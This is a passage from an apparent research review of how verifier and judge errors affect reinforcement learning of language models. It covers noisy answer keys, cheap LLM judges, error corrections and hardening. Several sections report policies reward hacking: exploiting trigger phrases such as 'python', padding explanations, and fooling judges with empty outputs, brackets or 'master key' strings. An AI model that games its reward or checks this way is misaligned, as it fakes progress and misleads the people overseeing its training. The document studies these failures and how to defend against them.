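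How much verifier error hurts training again depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) drew 96 answers to each question it corrupted and used the most common wrong one as the key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all keys were corrupted, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The study used its own verifier to decide which answers were wrong, so some of these keys may have been correct, as in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

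Real mistakes in labels can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. One author proposed each correction and another checked it. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original examples and once on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels.

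### Tests that let wrong programs through

A weak test suite also makes the same mistakes every time, but it did much less harm in an experiment by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi describe. Zhang trained models on MBPP with the original tests and with an extended set. The original tests had accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that the extended tests rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the original tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

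Unlike a wrong answer key, a weak test suite still accepts correct programs. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, not a higher one, so $J$ does not become negative. Each gap in the tests also tends to be specific to one problem, so the policy can't exploit it elsewhere. The inflated rewards still make progress harder to measure. A small audit can reduce the inflation. Sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

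### Cheap judges for rubric tasks

Plesner and colleagues studied the errors of real learned verifiers in training, using medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics. They screened 52 models and selected 12 as training verifiers. Each verifier judged up to three criteria per call and provided the rewards for training Qwen3 8B. On the medical tasks, the verifiers were also used to train the 1.7B and 4B versions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models on other tasks. These three reference judges also supplied the labels for measuring each verifier's accuracy.

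Plesner and colleagues highlight two low-cost ways to choose a verifier. One is to use Gemma 4 26B for everything. The other is to use the cheapest verifier that agrees with a reference judge on at least 80% of criteria, or the cheapest overall if none reaches 80%. For Qwen3 8B, the table compares both with the best training verifier in each setting.

| | Gemma 4 26B | Cheapest with 80% agreement |
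|---|---|---|
| Grading cost saved, relative to the reference judges | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Average gap to the best verifier | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 95% | 82% |
| Gap on the mixed set of medical tasks | 0.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Share of the improvement on that set | 99% | 46% |

Grading 1,000 medical responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus used only about four times as many tokens, so most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token. These figures exclude the other costs of training.

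Training with LFM2 24B, a very weak verifier, left Qwen3 1.7B well below its untrained score, though Qwen3 8B still improved. LFM2 24B had an F1 score of 0.54 on the hard medical tasks (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A higher F1 did not guarantee improvement. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of about 0.76 when judging its own responses and got worse after training on those judgments, while Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 and gave one of the best results.

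One likely reason is that GRPO only compares responses to the same question. If a judge wrongly credits all eight responses in a group with meeting a criterion, subtracting the group's average reward removes the error, but F1 still counts eight mistakes. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can do more harm if those mistakes favour bad responses over good ones.

The study does not prove that a cheap verifier is as good as a frontier one. Plesner and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the three reference judges, so the gaps are measured against the best of the 12 candidates. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, which makes its average look better than it would on a new task. They did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

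The reference judges may also share biases with the training verifiers. If all of them overrate long or confident answers, a policy could learn to write such answers and score higher without giving better medical advice. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of Opus's verdicts, but a sample that small shows only that its error rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. The study did not test specifically for exploitable biases. Gupta and Joshi also cite a less encouraging study, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, and only those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

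### Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

If the error rates are known, a team can try to undo their effect on training. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J},$$

the same formula that corrects a measured pass rate. In the running example, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Averaged over the verifier's errors, correct answers then earn exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another does not change the advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it after GRPO has standardised the rewards.

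As with pass rates, dividing by $J$ magnifies the noise. If 40% of verdicts are reversed, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2 instead of 1 and 0. A second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate and is more stable. A small language model can estimate that rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. The forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when Cai and colleagues simulated false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards.

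*Noise-corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues, estimates the error rates of reward models from a labelled sample and corrects for them, which raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. In its experiments, uncorrected random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These losses are much larger than in the other studies, but the runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, conditions under which the theory predicts lasting losses. The runs also left out clipping, GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points.

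Neither correction can reverse the rewards only on questions with a wrong key, because each uses an average error rate and doesn't identify those questions. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates, and it still brought no consistent improvement when half of the keys repeated the model's mistakes. Four other variants of GRPO did no better, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected labels. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy learns to trigger.

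## Training that exploits a verifier's false positives

A policy can learn to trigger a verifier's error if the error occurs on every output with a certain feature, but not if it occurs at random. Training then makes that feature more common, so the verifier errs more often. The measured reward rises while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

### How a false positive spreads

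Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase and judges all other answers correctly. The policy writes eight answers to a question it can't solve, and one of them happens to contain the phrase. A perfect verifier would reject all eight, and GRPO would leave the policy unchanged. This verifier accepts the answer with the phrase, which gets an advantage of 2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. The update makes both that answer and the phrase more probable. The phrase then appears more often in answers to other questions, and the verifier accepts those too.

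On questions that the policy can sometimes solve, an ordinary attempt earns the reward only if it is correct, while an answer with the phrase always earns the same reward. Answers with the phrase therefore earn more on average until the policy solves nearly everything. The table tracks a hypothetical policy whose ordinary attempts are right 60% of the time and whose answers with the phrase are always wrong.

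| Share of answers with the phrase | Measured reward | True accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 59% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 54% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 30% | 71% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, Youden's index is 0.98, so the theory for random errors would predict almost undisturbed training. But that theory assumes fixed error rates, and here the false positive rate depends on what the policy writes. In the last row every answer passes, so all advantages are zero and training can't correct the policy. If the phrase appeared in otherwise ordinary attempts, true accuracy would stay at 60% instead of falling, but learning would still stop once every answer contained the phrase.

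The policy first has to produce the phrase by chance. In a run that samples 128,000 answers, a phrase that occurs once in a million answers has a 12% chance of appearing at least once.

### Planted triggers in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers knew the true accuracy throughout training. They planted one kind of error at a time in the program and trained two models for 500 steps with each version. The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that the models then solved on the first attempt.

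| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
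| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums at the sampling temperature used in training. The trigger "python" therefore left both far worse than they started, while "Certainly" only stopped their improvement early.

With "Certainly", the models began their responses with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. For the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.0534.

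To predict which triggers do such damage, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage each output would get from an exact verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers ran 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four show the pattern:

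| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of sound reasoning, so training levelled off without collapsing. The other two had almost the same negative conditional advantage but led to opposite results. "Let me verify" was fairly rare, and it disappeared as training reinforced correct answers, which seldom contained it. "Reason step by" was twice as common, and it spread until the model repeated its instructions and never gave an answer.

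A verifier that makes fewer errors before training can still lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of values their verifier accepted, so that it lay only above or only below the correct answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the errors now pushed the model towards answers that were always too high or always too low.

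The results also depend on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that trigger did not harm it. Tolerating nearly correct answers had only limited the other two models' improvement, but it made this one collapse at most settings. The pattern held across three random seeds for each of the two main models, and it also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

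A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training slowed but did not collapse completely, and Qwen3-1.7B began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half of the time, neither model exploited it, and training was nearly normal. This is probably because a policy that solves the sums eventually gets more reward, since it is right 86% of the time and the trigger works only 80% or 50% of the time. On a task where a model's accuracy without the trigger stays below 50%, it might learn to exploit even the trigger that works half of the time.

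Policies also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected all answers in English, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B padded its answers with repeated English words, which misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Finally, Egashira and colleagues tested how often a true oracle is needed by replacing the faulty verifier with an exact one on some of the training steps. For the triggers that had caused a plateau, using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the trigger "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the oracle on every second step. Even then, the trigger usually survived, because the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier accepted all such answers, so its steps provided no training signal and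 the policy learned only from the oracle's steps. Using the oracle on half of the steps saves at most half of the resources needed to use it throughout.

### A tuned verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues saw a real verifier fail in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with Math-Verify judging each answer first and a small language model judging only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. In one run the small model was an unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and in another it was R1-Distill-Verifier, a version they had fine-tuned for verification. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the fine-tuned version had higher recall (0.62 versus 0.49) and higher precision (0.73 versus 0.68).

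At each saved checkpoint, the researchers drew 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o to grade the policy's answers. With the untuned verifier, the training reward stayed close to the GPT-4o grades. With the tuned verifier, the reward jumped at around iteration 450 without a matching rise in the GPT-4o grades. Benchmark accuracy fell and training collapsed. Most of the wrong answers that the verifier accepted were either a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long string of random characters.

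Comparing only the best checkpoints would hide the collapse and make the two verifiers look equally good. The run with the untuned verifier peaked at an average benchmark score of 58.3, and the run that collapsed peaked at 58.1. Both scores are above the 55.1 for rules alone.

It is unclear why the policy exploited only one of the two verifiers. In the researchers' separate test with false answers, the tuned verifier accepted more stray symbols than the untuned one but fewer random strings. With only one training run per verifier, the difference may be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs against a different judge on the MATH dataset collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

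Deterministic checks can fail in the same way if they test a substitute for the real goal. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which a model must find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the model's rule produces. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. The reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250.

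### Access rules with an exact true score

Most of these studies use another imperfect verifier as the oracle. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by studying access rules, where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. Each request, for example an AI agent's attempt to send an email, has features such as the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains passwords. The program goes through all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values to find every smallest set of values that settles the decision, whatever the other values are.

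The policy explains each decision in two to four sentences, and an explanation's true score is an F1 that compares the facts it cites with the facts that matter. Late in one run, an explanation cited eight facts, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55. A verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision gave it 1.00.

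The researchers built seven faulty verifiers, each with one part of the exact scoring changed, and trained Qwen3-4B against each for 150 steps. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table gives the results for new sets of rules, with two figures where there were two runs. A positive bias means the verifier's scores are too high on average.

| Verifier | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
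|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no needed fact is missing | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact's citation status 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't tell related facts apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
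| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes of training against faulty verifiers. The policy exploited the first two verifiers by padding its explanations. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's score on new rules reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. Random misreadings weakened the training signal. The last three verifiers did little or no harm, because they ranked explanations almost correctly even when their scores were too high or too low.

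An audit before training can predict the outcome. The researchers wrote test explanations with known citations. Some were faithful, and others were padded, incomplete, irrelevant or wrong about the decision. They then computed each verifier's selection error and bias. A high selection error points to exploitation if the bias is positive and to dilution if it is negative. A low selection error points to no harm. A short pilot run also measures how often all answers in a group get the same reward, which reveals a verifier that will soon stop providing a useful training signal.

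In the first series of runs, the audit came after training, so the audit figures in the table explain those results but did not predict them. A second implementation provided a real test of prediction, and the same four outcomes recurred. Padding did much less harm there, however, and neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained why. Random misreadings had done nearly as much harm as padding in the first series, but at the same 15% rate they caused a drop of less than 0.02 in the second implementation. A negative bias therefore does not guarantee mild effects.

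The policy's starting ability mattered too. Phi-3.5-mini at first lost only 0.017 to padding, less than the margin of error, but it lost 0.087 after longer preparatory training. A policy may need some skill before it can exploit a verifier, so if a weak model doesn't exploit a verifier in training, a stronger one still might.

The harmless language model, Claude Haiku, only listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a fixed formula turned the list into a score. The experiment also had only one run. The result supports giving a model a narrow reading task, but it provides little evidence about a judge that awards an overall mark.

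### Wrong verdicts and badly written rubrics

When a rubric supplies the reward, a policy can gain undeserved credit in two ways. The verifier may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training, judged the same responses by the same rubrics.

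To find wrong verdicts, the researchers checked the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited every 25 steps and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions as the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

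The weak verifier is the judge that Gupta and Joshi tested on medical rubrics. They report 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These are percentages of all criteria, since they and the verifier's 82.9% agreement with the panel add up to 100%. The verifier's false positive rate among the criteria that responses failed to meet must be higher than 10.3%.

GPT-5.4 and a smaller model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. For example, if a criterion asks for advice to see a doctor within a day and the reason why, a verifier might give credit to a response that includes only the advice. In another 35% of cases, the verifier inferred something the response never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes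 as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting criteria with several parts should help with either kind of verifier.

A strong verifier did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, panel models that used the rubrics chose the trained policy's response over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models chose the original model's response on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

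Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of rewarding criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly lowered the share of penalising criteria that they met. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, kept rising under the strong verifier and so did not reveal the problem, but its rubrics also mostly reward content.

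In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to rate long lists with several errors below shorter, accurate responses, which may have favoured the original model. No people compared the responses. The link between the rubrics' weights and the lower quality is only a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how training can also exploit the way criteria are added up. In a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six minor items. A response that covers all six minor items but omits the ambulance scores 0.6, while one that mentions the ambulance and one minor item scores 0.5. Training favours the first response, even though the verifier judges every criterion correctly. One remedy is to give credit for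 a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them.

### Warning signs during training

The training reward alone can't reveal exploitation because it rises in both good and bad runs. The clearest sign is a growing gap between it and a more trusted score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy answers a fixed set of questions unlike those in training every 20 steps. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the answers. A steady gap between their scores may only mean that the training judge is lenient. If the gap widens while the stronger judge's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

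These checks have to continue for the whole run. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a rubric judge to tell when exploitation began (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent that did not know the biases flagged all six affected runs.

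A stronger judge used to catch exploitation may share the weaknesses of the judge used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against judges that reason before judging produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge. These outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. People should therefore also read some of the accepted outputs. If 3% of accepted outputs use the same trick, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

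Changes in the outputs can also be a warning, but they differ between runs. Responses shrank to a few words in the run that ended in "Thought Process:", and Egashira and colleagues' model repeated its own instructions. With rubrics, responses to medical questions grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak verifier and 2.8 times under the strong one. In the two runs with the sufficiency check, explanations got slightly shorter while the number of cited facts rose, from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Monitoring length alone would have missed this padding, so it helps to count whatever the verifier might reward too easily.

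Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure for rubric training that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable the policy finds those responses without and with the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Under the weak verifiers, it stopped rising or fell back while the training reward was still climbing, which makes it a useful signal for when to stop. But it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't detect a rubric that rewards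 the wrong things.

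## Combining rules and models, and hardening the model

A rule that compares short answers with a key seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects many correct ones. A natural first defence is to run the rule on every answer and have a model judge only those the rule rejects. The model then judges fewer answers and can't overturn the rule's acceptances.

### Rules first, then a model

Suppose a rule accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The model is the verifier from the running example, which accepts 90% and 20%. If their errors are independent, they treat 500 correct and 500 wrong answers like this:

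| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 450 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Model alone | 450 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Model judges the rule's rejections | 495 | 108 | 0.77 |
| Accept only if both accept | 405 | 2 | 0.81 |

Sending the rule's rejections to the model recovers 45 of the 50 correct answers the rule missed, but it also accepts nearly all of the model's false positives. Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer removes almost all false positives, but it keeps the rule's 50 false negatives and adds 45 from the model.

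Both combinations have a lower $J$ than the rule alone. Let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the model accepts among the rule's rejections. Asking the model raises $J$ only if

$$(1-\text{TPR}_{\text{rule}})\,t > (1-\text{FPR}_{\text{rule}})\,f.$$

With this rule and $t = 0.9$, $f$ must be below about 9%. The small model general-verifier easily meets that condition. In Huang and colleagues' test on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its $t$ was 0.86 and its $f$ was about 2%. With those rates, the combination would accept 493 correct answers and about 20 wrong ones, and $J$ would be 0.95. A weaker model can still help if the rule misses half of the correct answers, as rules do in general science.

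The choice also affects how easily the verifier can be attacked. A response with no answer fails the rule, so under the first arrangement it always goes to the model, which may accept it. Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a verifier of this kind with brackets and random characters. Requiring both the rule and the model to accept would have blocked those responses. That arrangement suits a gate where a false acceptance does great harm and a false rejection only requires another attempt.

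On ordinary answers, Huang and colleagues found that adding a model to a rule-based verifier raised recall by about 3 percentage points on average and kept precision above 98%. Using the combination in training raised the best average benchmark score by 3.2 points under a rule-based grader, but by only 2.0 under GPT-4o. On one benchmark, Minerva Math, the combination scored 3.7 points higher than rules alone under the rule-based grader and 3.3 points lower under GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi, citing a later version of the study, report a gain of 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time.

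For its second stage, *TinyV* uses a smaller model of the same name, with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers, to reply only "True" or "False". It runs only when a rule called Prime Verifier has rejected an answer, and it receives the question, the key and the extracted answer.

The main benefit for training is that fewer groups of answers get no reward. Early in training, the rule-based Prime Verifier found no correct answer among the eight samples for about 50% of questions. When two larger language models rechecked the answers, the figure fell to 35%. The rule was therefore giving no reward on many of the hardest questions that the policy could already sometimes solve.

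Training with TinyV raised the average scores of two Qwen2.5 models by 2.6 and 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the developers chose because Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer to each. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. Gupta and Joshi also note that TinyV's false positive rate, which determines whether a policy could exploit TinyV, is unreported.

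More accurate verdicts often improve training surprisingly little. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify judges answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, yet using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. This may be partly because policies adapt to a rule. Policies trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in a box so that the rule could parse them, and a false negative does no lasting harm if the policy can avoid it by changing its format.

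### Giving the model less to read

A second defence is to have a program extract the final answer and pass only that to the model. The program rejects any response that has no final answer. The policy can't earn a reward with a persuasive introduction, because the model never receives it.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that even a very simple check would catch many of the wrong outputs a judge accepts. They trained a small policy against an unmodified Qwen3-30B judge in 20 runs, and the judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs, 88% of which were empty. One line of code could have rejected the empty ones. The policy might then have found another way to fool the judge, but nobody has tested that.

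Requiring a final answer also removes a weakness of verifiers that reason before deciding. Li and colleagues used general-verifier as the reward in five further runs, all of which collapsed. When a response was cut off or contained no answer, the verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted it.

A program that extracts the boxed answer can still pass junk to the verifier, such as an opening bracket. The program should therefore also require at least one letter or digit, limit the answer's length, and reject text that imitates the labels in the verifier's prompt. But filtering can't remove every trick, since ordinary words also fooled Qwen3-30B.

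For short answers, the model should usually give its verdict without reasoning first. xVerify, which does this, was the hardest to fool in Huang and colleagues' tests. A version of TinyV that wrote an analysis first trained the policy about as well as the version that didn't, but the run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Long formulas are an exception, since general-purpose models that reasoned did best on them.

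### Training the verifier on hostile examples

If the model still accepts empty or misleading answers, a team can train it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM this way. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, an answer key, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step response to the question. They kept only the first sentence of each new response, which usually only announces what the problem asks for, and labelled that sentence as an incorrect answer. They then added these 20,000 examples to the original 160,000 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the full set.

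The training also protected Master-RM against the punctuation marks among the master keys, although the new examples were all sentences. Most of the average improvement, however, came from ordinary verification examples. Fine-tuning the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, which produced Multi-sub RM, cut its average acceptance of master keys from 12.6% to 1.1%. The new adversarial examples mainly removed the remaining weak spots.

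The method needs no human labeling, but it was tested only on fixed responses, not in training. When Li and colleagues checked whether the strings from their search also worked on other models, at least one string still fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set.

Li and colleagues also tested a hardened judge in training. To harden it, they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge had to accept. The other half included misleading strings from their search, realistic wrong answers, and solutions with the strings embedded in them. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B against the original Qwen3-30B judge and against the hardened one, with ten runs of 8,000 outputs for each judge and dataset.

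| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Share of all outputs that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

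Hardening prevented every collapse caused by false positives, but two of the ten hardened runs on MATH still failed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 words. The correctness figures are rough because they come from searching the output for the reference answer.

The hardened judges were still open to new attacks. Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and found 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. Across four hardened judges, at least one of the new strings worked on 8.75% to 31% of questions, and on 10.25% for the Qwen3-30B judge used in training. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy did not find these gaps in 500 steps, but a stronger policy or a longer run might. Nobody has yet trained a larger policy against the hardened judge. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so the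 larger policy exploited the judge less even before it was hardened.

The choice of hostile strings used in training can matter more than their number. For Omni-Judge, Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine kinds, such as imitations of chat formatting or of the answer key. Without hardening, strings unseen in training fooled the judge on 30% of questions. Training on ten strings that covered all nine kinds cut that rate to 4%, while training on the ten most effective strings, which came from fewer kinds, raised it to 98%. With a judge based on Qwen2.5, changing the number of strings hardly mattered. A team should therefore test a hardened verifier on kinds of attack that it left out of training. It should also check that the verifier still accepts correct answers, since Omni-Judge's true positive rate fell to 83.5% with only five strings.

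Programs can be hardened as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of tool-using agents in which stricter grading scripts cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the real tasks.

### Letting the rule decide and the model rank

So far, the model's verdict has counted as much as the rule's. A safer arrangement lets the model only rank answers that the rule treats alike. *Hybrid Reinforcement* does this with a method called HERO. For each question, it divides the answers into those that the rule accepts and those that it rejects. A reward model scores every answer, and HERO rescales the scores within each set so that $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is

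$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer,}\\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts it.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05. The rule accepts one answer, which the reward model scores 2, and rejects three others, which it scores 1, 3 and 5. The accepted answer gets a reward of 0.95, and the others get −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The reward model scored two of the rejected answers above the accepted one, but their rewards are still far lower.

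HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on 2,000 problems of each type. The first number in each cell is the average on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the second is the average on two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Training problems | Rule alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
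|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead over the reward model was small when the rule could accept few answers. Most of the benefit came from ranking rejected answers rather than accepted ones. Ranking rejected answers is also risky, because if the rule rejects every answer to a question, only the reward model's ranking is left, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges even tiny differences. If the three rejected answers in the example above were the whole group, they would get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A small $\alpha$ therefore doesn't limit the reward model's influence on questions that the policy can't solve.

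*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a learned score only on questions where the rule rejects every answer. If the rule accepts some answers and rejects others, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If it rejects them all, a process reward model scores each step of each solution. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a step followed by low-scoring steps gets less credit. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gives its steps credits of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit for the question and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantages.

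The paper's abstract reports that accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative gains, so going from two to three correct answers on the 30-question AIME test counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that needs no learned score, achieved 1.8 of the smaller model's 3.0-point gain.

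The strongest evidence in the paper concerns the gate, meaning the condition that the rule must first reject every answer. These are average accuracies of the smaller model, which scored 24.8 with the rule alone:

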